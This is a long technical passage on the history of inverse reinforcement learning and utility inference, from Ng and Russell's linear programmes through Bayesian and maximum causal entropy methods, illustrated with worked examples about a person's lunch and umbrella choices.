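Hanna may find both lunches delicious and salad only slightly better, say (0.9, 1). These values fit her behaviour as well as any in the table, but the first rule would give doughnuts the lowest possible value. Her data determine only the order of the two numbers. Later Bayesian methods replaced rules like these with explicit prior probabilities over reward functions.

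The sudden switch at λ = 2 is typical. Ng and Russell found a critical weight above which the recovered reward is zero and below which it stays well away from zero, and they suggested choosing λ just below that weight. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive a formula for the critical weight, though in practice they search for it by repeatedly halving an interval. They also point out that R_max affects only the scale of the reward, not which states get a non-zero reward.

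The rules of thumb can work well when the true reward suits them. The lecture slides *1. Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning 2. Apprenticeship* describe Ng and Russell's experiments. In the simplest, an agent started in the bottom-left corner of a five-by-five grid and got a reward of 1 in the top-right square. It could move in four directions, with a 30 per cent chance of moving at random instead. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reproduces the estimated rewards for this kind of grid, and they became simpler as the penalty weight rose. But this was an easy test, because the penalty favours rewards that are zero in most squares, and the true reward was zero in 24 of the 25.

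Zhu and colleagues ran the same linear programme on a 16-by-16 grid in 1.65 seconds. The cosine similarity between the recovered and true rewards was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match up to scale and a random guess would score about 0. The best policy under the recovered reward agreed with the true one in 94 per cent of states. Since the inequalities force the observed policy to be optimal, the other 6 per cent were presumably states where two or more actions tied for best under the recovered reward.

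### Larger problems and sampled behaviour

Listing a separate reward for every state is impossible when there are infinitely many states. One of Ng and Russell's test problems was a car in a valley that has to reach the top of a hill, where the state consists of the car's position and velocity, both continuous. For such cases their second algorithm writes the reward as a weighted sum of known *features* of the state:

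R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s).

The reward is a weighted sum of features, α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, and in the car problem the features were 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped curves. The value of a policy is a weighted sum with the same weights, where each αᵢ multiplies the value the policy would have if φᵢ were the whole reward. The optimality conditions therefore remain linear in the unknown α's, and linear programming still works. There are infinitely many states, each with one or more conditions, so the algorithm checks the conditions only at a large sample of states.

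The features may also be unable to express the true reward, in which case perhaps no useful set of weights satisfies all the conditions. Ng and Russell therefore allowed violations but counted them double. If the agent's action beats an alternative by x, the objective rises by x, and if it loses by x, the objective falls by 2x. They made this allowance for the limits of the observer's features, not for mistakes by the agent.

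The third algorithm doesn't need the agent's full policy, only recordings of its behaviour. It does need a simulator and a way of finding the best policy for any reward function. It starts with one randomly chosen policy for comparison and then repeats the following steps:

1. Estimate how much of each feature the agent collects, and how much each comparison policy collects, by averaging over many runs.
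2. Choose the weights that make the agent's total reward exceed those of the comparison policies by as much as possible, again counting shortfalls double.
3. Find the best policy for the resulting reward and add it to the comparison set.

The researcher stops when satisfied with the result. Ng and Russell tested the procedure on a continuous square with sides of length 1, where each move covered 0.2 plus random noise and the reward was 1 in a small corner region and 0 elsewhere. They used 225 features and 5,000 runs of 30 steps for each policy. The policy that was optimal for the recovered reward differed from the true optimal policy by 3 to 10 per cent, but did not perform significantly worse under the true reward. A lecture from Brown University (2024) describes the procedure as not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

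### Matching the expert's performance

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) aimed to match an expert's performance, whether or not they found the true reward. Their motivating example was driving, which involves trading off speed, lane, distance from other cars and much else. Although they could both drive, they were not confident that they could write down a reward function for driving well.

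They again assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), with each feature between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights adding up to at most 1. The *feature expectations* μ(π) of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of each feature, so the policy's value is w·μ(π). If a learner's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, its value is also within ε of the expert's for every permitted w. The learner can therefore match the expert's performance without knowing the true w.

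Their algorithm resembles Ng and Russell's third. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, then finds the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. Geometrically, this means finding a plane that separates the expert's feature expectations from those of the policies on the list. The algorithm stops when no weights give the expert a margin of more than ε. It can then mix the policies on the list so that their average feature expectations match the expert's.

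Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features, k. They also proved that

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough to come within ε of the expert's performance with probability 1 − δ. This bound is very cautious. They tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 squares with 64 features and γ = 0.99. To guarantee a result within a tenth of the maximum possible total reward, with 95 per cent confidence, the formula asks for about 100,000 demonstrations. In the experiment a handful brought the learner close to the expert, far fewer than it took to succeed by copying the expert's action in each square.

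For the driving experiment, one author drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" one that meant hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm imitated all five, though a person inspected its list of policies and chose the final one. The recovered weights mostly made sense. Collisions got a negative weight for the nice driver and a positive one for the nasty driver. But Abbeel and Ng warn that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, and some look odd. In one style, the driver kept to the verge on the right of the road and returned only to hit cars in the right lane. He spent 71 per cent of the time on the verge and 29 per cent in the lane, yet the recovered weight for the lane was slightly higher than the weight for the verge (0.059 against 0.056).

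Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't require the expert to be optimal, only to be trying to maximise a reward, "without necessarily succeeding". But the guarantee is weak when choices are imperfect, as Hanna's ten lunches show. Suppose the features are the numbers of salads and doughnuts, and the algorithm starts from a policy of always buying doughnuts. It then finds the policy of always buying salads, and it can match her record by mixing the two in proportions of 30 to 70. In Abbeel and Ng's construction, the learner picks one of the policies at random, once, at the start, so an assistant would have a 70 per cent chance of buying Hanna salads for ever and a 30 per cent chance of buying her doughnuts for ever.

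On average this is exactly as good for Hanna as her own choices, for any reward that depends only on the two totals. If the three doughnuts were mistakes, the assistant's choices leave her as badly off as those mistakes did. If she likes variety, her reward isn't a weighted sum of these features, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the reward is from such a sum. Alternatively, a person can pick a policy from the list, which is sure to contain one at least nearly as good as Hanna's own. But to choose between a policy of only salads and one of only doughnuts, that person would already have to know which lunch she prefers.

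### Making room for violations

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted to teach off-road robots to choose routes. An engineer can usually draw a good route on a map, but finds it much harder to specify the costs of grass, slopes and trees that would make a planner choose it. Their method looks for feature weights w under which each demonstrated route scores better than every alternative. The required margin depends on a loss L that measures how different the alternative is, so a route through a building might have to score much worse than one a metre to the left. For every alternative,

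w·f(shown route) + ζ ≥ w·f(alternative) + L(alternative),

where f adds up the features along a route. The number ζ is a *slack variable*, which can't be negative and measures how far the demonstration falls short of the required margin. The method minimises the size of the weights plus a penalty on the slack. Setting all the weights to zero no longer solves the problem for free, because every alternative with a positive loss would then require slack.

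In one test, the researchers trained the system on a single example route on a satellite image. It learned to follow roads in a different region of the map when the example followed a road, and to stay among trees when the example did. They also used data from a helicopter's laser scanner to train a classifier to predict the next step directly. The classifier got 70 to 85 per cent of steps right but produced poor routes, while the planner with learned costs often produced the desired ones.

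Slack lets the method cope with Hanna's three doughnuts. Treat each lunch as a separate demonstration, let choosing the other lunch have a loss of 1, and let d be the utility of salad minus that of the doughnut. For d between −1 and 1, each salad day needs slack of 1 − d and each doughnut day needs 1 + d. If the penalty on slack is heavy enough for us to ignore the size of the weights, the method minimises

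7(1 − d) + 3(1 + d) = 10 − 4d,

which makes d = 1. Nine salads and one doughnut would also give d = 1, so a much more consistent record makes no difference. Ratliff and colleagues also allow a penalty on the square of the slack, which they used in their experiments. With that penalty, seven salads give d = 0.4 and nine give d = 0.8. Neither penalty comes from a theory of why Hanna buys doughnuts, so there is no reason to think that either value of d measures how much more she likes salad. This may not matter for a robot, since Ratliff and colleagues set out to imitate routes and make no assumption that a true reward function exists.

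### Why one mistake is enough

Exact revealed-preference tests could show only that Hanna was indifferent between her two lunches, and the linear programme has the same weakness without slack. Suppose she buys 999 salads and, somewhere in the middle, one doughnut. She has chosen both lunches after a salad, so both must have been optimal at that point, which requires V₁ = V₂ and therefore R₁ = R₂. The margin is zero, so any penalty on large rewards makes the answer (0, 0).

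The two-state canteen is an extreme case, but the problem is general. As Rawat and Rust explain, almost every reward function makes one action strictly best in each state, so an optimal agent has no reason to vary its behaviour in a given state. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) proves a related result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The weights must define a plane that separates the expert's actions from all the available actions the expert didn't take. If there is no such plane at any time step, the only reward that fits is zero everywhere. A single mistaken action can rule out every plane that would otherwise have worked.

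Ng and Russell's third algorithm tolerates some departures from optimal behaviour, but not enough for Hanna's original ten lunches. Suppose its first comparison policy chooses each lunch by tossing a coin. Hanna buys salad more often than this policy does, so the algorithm gives salad a reward of 1 and doughnuts −1. The best policy for that reward is to buy salad every day, and the algorithm adds this policy to the comparison set. If d is again the reward for salad minus the reward for doughnuts, Hanna's average reward per lunch is 0.2d higher than the coin-toss policy's and 0.3d lower than the always-salad policy's. Shortfalls count double, so the objective is 0.2d − 0.6d, which is negative for any positive d. It is also negative for any negative d, because Hanna's doubled shortfall against the coin-toss policy then outweighs her advantage over the always-salad policy. The algorithm therefore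 returns d = 0, which would mean that she is indifferent.

Ng and Russell saw the difficulty and listed noise in the agent's choices among the open problems. For behaviour far from optimal, they suggested looking for reward functions that are consistent only within particular regions of the state space. Zhu and colleagues similarly divide the record into periods and fit a separate reward to each, because they found that their programme tends to return zero when an animal in an experiment pursues several goals in turn. They demonstrate this on a simulated snake that chases a target around a grid. The target jumps to a new square each time the snake reaches it, so separate rewards make sense because the snake's goal really does change. Applied to Hanna's lunches, the same method would fit a reward for salad to seven days and a reward for doughnuts to the other three, so no doughnut would count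 as a mistake.

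## Nielsen and Jensen's utility learning from inconsistent decisions, 2001 to 2004

Inconsistent choices caused the same trouble for computer scientists who modelled decisions with *influence diagrams*. An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. To solve one, a computer needs probabilities for what the decision-maker is unsure about and utilities for what she wants. Nielsen and Jensen (2004) pointed out in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior* that there were several methods for learning the probabilities from a database, but few people had tried to learn the utilities. Their paper proposed two algorithms for learning the utilities when the decision-maker contradicts herself.

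### Influence diagrams

Jensen and Nielsen later surveyed the subject in *Probabilistic decision graphs for optimization under uncertainty* (2013). An influence diagram has three kinds of node. A *chance node* represents something the decision-maker doesn't control and has a table of probabilities. A *decision node* lists her options. A *utility node* assigns a number to each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. If there are several utility nodes, their numbers are added together.

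An arrow into a decision node means that the decision-maker knows the value of the variable at the other end when she decides. She also remembers everything she knew and did earlier. This makes it easy to describe someone with incomplete information, whereas the agent in an MDP sees the whole state. In Jensen and Nielsen's poker example, a player deciding whether to call knows his own cards and how many cards his opponent exchanged, and must infer his opponent's likely hand from these.

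Suppose Hanna decides each morning whether to take an umbrella to work. Her diagram has one chance node for the forecast and another for whether it rains, a decision node for the umbrella, and a utility node. An arrow runs from the forecast to the decision, because she reads it before she leaves. Without the umbrella she will get wet or stay dry. With it she stays dry but has to carry it, and we can assume that this is equally annoying in any weather. If the chance of rain is p, her expected utilities are

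EU(take) = carry and EU(leave) = p × wet + (1 − p) × dry,

where *carry*, *wet* and *dry* are the utilities of the three outcomes.

### One inequality for each decision

Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001), in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, assumed that the agent always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Hansen, Lok and Poulsen (2005), in *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing*, a student thesis that Nielsen supervised, explain how the method works. The observer knows the probabilities, so the expected utility of any option is a weighted sum of unknown utilities. Each observed decision must do at least as well as every alternative, and each of these comparisons is a linear inequality. If Hanna takes her umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.4, then

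carry ≥ 0.4 × wet + 0.6 × dry.

Since the scale is arbitrary, we can set dry to 1 and wet to 0, which gives carry ≥ 0.6. If she leaves the umbrella at home when the chance is 0.2, then carry ≤ 0.8. These inequalities define a *feasible space*, the set of utilities that explain every decision so far.

Chajewska and colleagues chose among the utilities in that space by assuming that the observer has a prior probability distribution over utility functions. Suppose she starts by considering every value of carry between 0 and 1 equally likely. Hanna's two decisions rule out everything below 0.6 and above 0.8, and the values in between stay equally likely, so the average is 0.7. An observer who knew that most commuters hate umbrellas would start with a different prior and arrive at a lower figure. Unlike Ng and Russell's rules of thumb, a prior requires the observer to state how likely she considers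 each utility. Hansen and colleagues doubted that anyone would have a suitable prior for a person whose preferences change, so they used the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside the feasible space, which here is also 0.7.

Hanna's uncertainty about whether it will rain helps the observer. If she knew, she would take the umbrella on wet days and leave it on dry ones, which would show only that she ranks carrying it above getting wet and below staying dry without it. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) makes the same point about other choices between two options. For example, someone's decisions about whether to convict people who may be innocent show how they weigh convicting the innocent against letting criminals go free.

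Sequences of decisions are harder, because the value of an early decision depends on what the person would do later, including in situations that never came up. Hansen and colleagues give an example with two decisions and three final outcomes. After the first decision, chance could have led to a situation where nobody saw the agent choose. One option there would have given the outcomes probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the other 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. She would have taken the better one, but which is better depends on the utilities the observer is trying to find, and the comparison is no longer linear.

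Chajewska and colleagues kept it linear by using generous bounds. To value the first decision she made, the observer gives each outcome the larger of its two probabilities (0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to 1.6). To value the one she rejected, he uses the smaller. This never excludes the true utilities, but it admits some false ones. Utilities of 0, 1 and 0 satisfy every inequality in the example, but an agent with those utilities would have made the other first decision, which is worth 0.61 to her, compared with 0.475 for the one observed. When Hansen and colleagues tested their own version of the method on an agent whose preferences never changed, the inferred utilities reproduced only about 80 per cent of the cases they were inferred from.

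### Two mornings that contradict each other

Now suppose that Hanna takes her umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.4 and leaves it at home when the chance is 0.5. The inequalities are

carry ≥ 0.4 × wet + 0.6 × dry and 0.5 × wet + 0.5 × dry ≥ carry.

Combining them gives 0.5 × wet + 0.5 × dry ≥ 0.4 × wet + 0.6 × dry, which simplifies to wet ≥ dry. If being dry is at least as good as being wet, then wet, dry and carry must all be equal. The only utility function that fits is the trivial one, under which Hanna doesn't care what happens. Hansen and colleagues use strict inequalities to exclude this solution, but then no utility function fits. The prior can't help either, because it is only used to choose among utility functions that satisfy the inequalities.

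Without the assumption about being dry, utilities of 1 for wet, 0 for dry and 0.45 for carry explain both mornings perfectly. On this stranger interpretation, Hanna enjoys getting rained on and leaves the umbrella at home when rain is likely enough.

More mornings would rule out that explanation, but they wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the observer has this record:

| Chance of rain | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
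| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes umbrella | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

The 40 and 50 per cent mornings still require wet ≥ dry and the others require dry ≥ wet, so the only solution is again that Hanna is indifferent between all three outcomes. Yet almost anyone would conclude that she takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is above about 45 per cent. Nielsen and Jensen were referring to this kind of failure when they wrote that existing methods may find only a trivial utility function. They considered it a practical problem because real decision-makers are rarely consistent enough for one utility function to explain all their decisions.

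### Random deviations from a true utility function

In the paper's abstract, Nielsen and Jensen say they interpret inconsistent behaviour as random deviations from an underlying, true utility function. Under this interpretation, a decision makes some utilities less probable without ruling any of them out.

The logit rule gives a simple illustration, though it isn't necessarily the form that Nielsen and Jensen chose for the deviations. Keep dry at 1 and wet at 0, and let β = 10. The probability that Hanna takes the umbrella is then

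1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (carry − (1 − p)))).

The eight choices in the table are most probable when the value of carry is 0.55, which corresponds to taking the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 45 per cent. The probability of all eight choices is then about 0.077. This is about twenty times the 0.004 given by the trivial utility function, which makes every choice a coin toss. Hanna chose the worse option on the 40 and 50 per cent mornings, but only by 0.05 each time.

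This result depends on the six consistent mornings. With only the two that conflict, the coin toss gives a probability of 0.25 and a carry of 0.55 gives 0.14, so the trivial function fits better. To avoid the trivial solution, an observer who allows for noise therefore also needs a fair number of consistent decisions, or a prior on which Hanna probably cares about getting wet.

Nielsen and Jensen proposed a batch algorithm, which learns from a collection of decisions together, and an adaptive one, which they recommend when preferences change over time. They report that both are computationally feasible and that the estimates move towards the true utility function even with very few observations. Checking this requires knowing the true utility function, which is possible with a simulated decision-maker but not with a real one. The result is encouraging for people whose errors are random in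 the way the algorithms assume, but it can't show that real people make errors of that kind.

Nielsen and Jensen's contribution was a way to take inconsistent behaviour into account when learning utilities for influence diagrams. *Inferring Preferences in Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis Using a Logistic Regression Model* (1984) had already proposed a maximum likelihood method for people with circular preferences, and economists had been fitting logit models since the 1970s. *Utility Extraction*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, is therefore too generous in calling Nielsen and Jensen the first to describe algorithms that can take inconsistent behaviour into account.

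### When preferences change

A batch algorithm that assumes one fixed utility function gives old and recent choices equal weight. Suppose Hanna takes her umbrella only when the chance of rain is above 60 per cent, then buys a much lighter one in July and starts taking it whenever the chance is above 30 per cent. An observer who pools the whole year's choices will estimate a threshold somewhere in between, which describes her badly both before and after the change. An adaptive algorithm can follow the change, but it has to rely less on old decisions, so its estimates rest on less evidence.

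Hansen and colleagues distinguish three reasons why recorded decisions might be inconsistent. The utilities can change gradually, which they call *drift*, or jump to quite different values, which they call *fluctuation*. The third reason, *noise*, affects a single observation, after which the old pattern returns. Noise in their sense comes from outside, for example from a faulty humidity sensor or a database error, whereas Nielsen and Jensen's random deviations are part of the decision-maker's own behaviour.

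The distinction between changed preferences and noise matters because Hansen and colleagues still use inequalities, and it determines which ones they remove or weaken when some conflict. If preferences have drifted or jumped, they delete the oldest decisions until some utilities fit the rest. They also consider weakening each old inequality a little with every new decision, so that after about ten it no longer rules out any utilities. If the problem is noise, they mostly suspect the newest decision. During the first few conflicts, though, they also try removing older ones, because a bad record may go unnoticed until a later decision contradicts it.

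Suppose Hanna took her umbrella on Monday, when the chance of rain was 40 per cent, and left it behind on Tuesday, when it was 50. An observer who believes her preferences have changed will discard Monday and conclude that her utility for carrying the umbrella is at most 0.5, while one who thinks Tuesday was a fluke will discard Tuesday and conclude that it is at least 0.6. Two decisions are not enough to tell which observer is right. Hansen and colleagues suggest that an observer who knows how often noise occurs can treat new decisions that conflict with earlier ones as noise until conflicts become more frequent than that, and then start to suspect a change. But the rate of noise is often unknown, so they assume in the end that noise and changing preferences never occur together, which is hard to believe of a person observed for a year.

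The effect of a variable missing from the diagram can also look like a change in preferences. Hansen and colleagues imagine a bus driver who stays up late to watch football on Monday nights and drives differently on Tuesdays. If the diagram has no node for how well he slept, an adaptive algorithm will keep revising its estimate of his utilities in response to his tiredness. It will make a similar mistake about someone still finding out what she likes.

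### Known probabilities and unbiased errors

All these methods take the probabilities in the diagram as given and infer only the utilities. Hansen and colleagues state that the observer must know the probabilities as the agent perceives them. An accurate forecast isn't enough if Hanna doesn't believe it. Perhaps she looked out of the window and put the chance of rain at 60 per cent when the forecast was 40, and at 30 per cent when it was 50. Her two choices are then consistent with each other for any value of carry from 0.4 to 0.7, but an observer who relies on the forecast will mistake her good judgement for random error.

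In that case the contradiction at least hints that something is wrong, but a consistent false belief produces no contradiction. Suppose Hanna always thinks that rain is 20 percentage points likelier than the forecast, and that her true value for carry is 0.35. She takes the umbrella when she believes the chance of rain is above 65 per cent, which happens when the forecast is above 45 per cent. The observer again infers a carry of 0.55, and concludes that umbrellas bother her much less than they do. Because expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, an observer can mistake an error in her probabilities for a difference in her utilities. Evans and colleagues later tried to infer false beliefs together with preferences.

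Chajewska and colleagues also assumed that the agent isn't running a similar learning algorithm on the observer, because otherwise the two could keep predicting each other's predictions indefinitely. This assumption is harmless when the agent is deciding whether to take an umbrella, but it rules out many poker opponents.

Hanna's deviations are unlikely to be random, because people forget umbrellas far more often than they take one by accident. Suppose Hanna's true value for carry is 0.7, so that she wants the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 30 per cent, but she forgets it on six such mornings out of ten. Even when the chance is 80 per cent, she takes it only 40 per cent of the time. If the observer's model assumes that she is more likely to choose the better option, a long record of such mornings will lead him to conclude that she is better off without the umbrella even at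 an 80 per cent chance of rain, and so that her value for carry is below 0.2.

An observer whose model allows for forgetting could discover the mistake by comparing mornings with different forecasts. Hanna never takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is below 30 per cent, and above that she takes it 40 per cent of the time, however likely rain is. Someone who weighed the nuisance of an umbrella against the risk of getting wet would take it more often as the chance of rain rose.

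## Bayesian and maximum entropy methods, 2007 to 2011

Nielsen and Jensen had treated inconsistent decisions as random deviations from a true utility function. A few years later, IRL researchers did the same for long sequences of actions. They replaced the assumption that the agent always acts optimally with the logit rule.

### A probability for every reward function

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a prior probability P(R) for every reward function R, much as Chajewska and colleagues did for utilities. They assume that an agent in state s takes action a with probability

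P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ\*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ\*(s,b)),

where Q\*(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking a now and acting optimally ever after. They also assume that the agent's policy doesn't change over time, which lets the observer multiply the probabilities of separate choices. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Suppose an observer treats Hanna's ten lunches as separate choices, sets β = 1 and initially considers every gap between salad and doughnut equally likely. After seven salads and three doughnuts, the probability that she prefers salad is 91 per cent, and the average gap is 0.95. The most probable gap is 0.85, the same as the logit estimate. Another observer might expect most people to like the two lunches about equally. If that observer's prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of ½, the most probable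 gap is only 0.31.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest choosing the prior to suit the problem. A Laplacian prior, which peaks sharply at zero, suits problems where most states have negligible rewards. For adventure games they used a prior under which similar situations tend to have similar rewards, since it hardly matters whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure. This prior did significantly better than priors without this information.

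They also state that Ng and Russell's linear programme is a special case, which returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior if the expert's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it. The logarithm of the prior is a constant minus a multiple of Σ|R_i|, which is the programme's penalty on large rewards. The logarithm of the likelihood corresponds roughly to the margin. With two actions and a small β, it rises in proportion to the gap in Q-value, as the margin does, but with a larger β it levels off once the better action is almost certain. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) later fitted most of the other early IRL algorithms into the same framework.

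Exact calculation is impossible in problems of any size, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from the posterior with a random walk:

1. Pick a random reward function from a grid of possible ones and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function on the grid.
3. Recompute the Q-values of the current policy under the proposed rewards. If some action now beats the policy's choice, update the policy, which usually takes only a few steps.
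4. Move to the proposed reward function if its posterior probability is higher. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.

After many repetitions, the walk visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. Someone who needs a single policy can average the sampled rewards and find the best policy for the average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this policy has the smallest expected loss over the posterior, because the value of any fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards.

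Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. The simulated agents didn't follow the logit rule that the method assumes. One had not finished learning by trial and error, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method still recovered the rewards substantially more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and produced better policies.

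### Estimating how noisy the agent is

Ramachandran and Amir treat β as a known measure of confidence in the agent. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) gives β its own prior. Its sampler draws a reward function and a β together, computes the logit policy for the pair, and keeps or rejects the pair based on how well that policy explains the observed actions.

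In simulations on random MDPs and mazes, they inferred a reward function from a noisy demonstrator and then computed the best policy for it. This policy scored significantly higher than the demonstrator on the demonstrator's own reward function, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. Their versions of Ng and Russell's algorithm and of the 2007 Bayesian method did not beat the demonstrator on average. But every demonstrator followed the logit rule that the new sampler assumed, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on people.

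Since choices determine only the product of β and the rewards, the prior has to separate the two. In their experiments, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis let rewards range evenly from 0 to 1 and gave β an exponential prior with a mean of 1. If we apply these priors to Hanna and suppose she has bought an unlimited number of lunches in the same 7 to 3 proportion, the average estimate of the gap is about 0.52. Raising the prior mean of β to 5 lowers the estimate to about 0.33. The scale of the rewards does not affect which policy is best, so the learned policy can outperform the demonstrator without an accurate β.

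Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also criticise the formula that Ramachandran and Amir sample from as ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the approach. The formula multiplies the prior by exp(βΣQ\*) and leaves out the denominator of the logit rule, even though it depends on R. In Hanna's case, if both rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the prior is flat, the formula is proportional to exp(β(7 × salad + 3 × doughnut)). This is largest when both rewards equal 1, so the most probable conclusion is that Hanna likes both lunches equally. Nine salads and one doughnut would give the same answer. With the denominator restored, the most probable gap between the rewards is again 0.85.

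### Matching the evidence and otherwise staying random

An assistant trained with Abbeel and Ng's method could match Hanna's record by deciding once, with 70 per cent probability, to buy salad for ever, or by making a separate 70 per cent choice every day. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed choosing the probability distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among those matching the observed feature counts. Entropy, −Σ P log P, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Over ten lunches, the single decision has an entropy of 0.61 and the daily choices have ten times as much, so the rule selects the daily choices.

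The rule leads back to the logit form. Let ζ be a path, f(ζ) its feature counts and f̃ the average counts in the data. We want to maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) while keeping Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. Attaching a multiplier θ to each feature and a constant c to the second condition, and setting the derivative for each path to zero, gives

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + c = 0, so P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z,

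where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers behave exactly like reward weights, with each path's total reward equal to θ·f(ζ). Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. However, this derivation is about the observer's uncertainty. To treat θ as a measure of what someone wants, the observer still has to assume that people's choices depend on their wants in this way.

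The same weights maximise the likelihood of the data, which gives a simple way to find them. The average log-likelihood of a demonstration is θ·f̃ − log Z, and its gradient is

observed feature counts − expected feature counts.

If an observer starts with equal weights for salad and doughnuts, the model predicts five salads. Hanna bought seven, so the gradient is +2 for salad and −2 for doughnuts. Moving each weight by a tenth of its gradient opens a gap of 0.4 between the weights, and the model now predicts 6.0 salads. The next step raises the gap to 0.6 and the prediction to 6.5. The steps get smaller, and the gap settles at 0.85, where the model predicts seven. When the environment has no randomness, the log-likelihood has only one peak, so the search can't get stuck at a wrong answer.

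### Three routes from A to B

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate how their model differs from the Bayesian one with three equally good routes from A to B. At A, a driver can take route 3 or another road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. Under maximum entropy, each route has a probability of one third. The Bayesian model applies the logit rule at each junction. The two roads out of A lead to equally good best routes, so each gets a half, and the half for the splitting road then divides again:

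| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit rule over whole routes | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Logit rule at each junction, with ordinary Q-values | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Choosing step by step therefore favours routes with fewer branches, an effect that statisticians call *label bias*. If a driver uses all three routes equally often, he takes route 3 out of A only a third of the time, and an observer using the step-by-step model infers that route 3 is worse by ln 2/β.

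But treating whole routes as equal isn't always right either. Suppose routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small square they pass. A driver who is indifferent between passing the square and taking route 3 will probably do each half the time. Under the maximum entropy model, his choices would then imply that he prefers route 3, which is the red bus and blue bus problem again.

### Chance events and the soft Bellman equation

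The 2008 method has a more serious problem when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a driver can cross a railway by a bridge, which always gives a reward of −2, or by a level crossing, which gives 0 if the barrier is up and −4 if it is down. The barrier is equally likely to be up or down, so both routes give −2 on average. The 2008 algorithm averages the exponentials of the rewards, which gives ½e⁰ + ½e⁻⁴ = 0.51 for the level crossing and e⁻² = 0.14 for the bridge. It therefore predicts that he will take the level crossing 79 per cent of the time, as if he could partly control whether the barrier is up. If he takes each route half the time, the algorithm will infer that he dislikes something else about the level crossing.

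Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that maximising the entropy of whole paths favours actions with uncertain outcomes, because that entropy includes the randomness of the environment as well as that of the agent's choices. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, count only the entropy of each choice given what the agent knows at the time. The agent can't know whether the barrier will be down, so the barrier's randomness adds nothing to this entropy.

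To find the resulting policy, we again attach weights θ to the features, which turns them into a reward R(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a). The problem is then to maximise the total reward plus the total entropy of the choices. In the last period, the agent picks probabilities π(a) to maximise Σ π(a)(R(s,a) − log π(a)). At the best choice, R(s,a) − log π(a) is the same for every action, so π(a) is proportional to exp(R(s,a)), and the maximum is log Σ exp(R(s,a)). One period earlier the problem is the same, except that each action also leads to states whose values we now know. Working backwards in this way gives

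Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′),

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(βQ(s,a)),

and a policy that chooses a with probability exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))). This is the *soft Bellman equation*. Replacing the log-sum with a maximum turns it into the ordinary equation for optimal behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues fix β at 1, since the size of θ can do the same job. In the railway example, the equation averages the rewards themselves, so the bridge and the level crossing are equally likely.

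The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Start with a guess for the weights θ.
2. Work backwards from the last period with the soft Bellman equation to find Q, V and the policy.
3. Work forwards from the starting states, multiplying the policy's probabilities by the transition probabilities, to find how often the agent is expected to take each action in each state.
4. Multiply these frequencies by the features and add them up to get the expected feature counts.
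5. Move θ in the direction of the observed counts minus the expected counts, and return to step 2 until the difference is close to zero.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal entropy method on a simulated helicopter, using five demonstration flights by a hovering controller whose actions were noisy. No cost function made those flights optimal, and the controller they trained with maximum margin planning flew badly. A controller optimal for the costs learned by the causal entropy method hovered better than the demonstrations.

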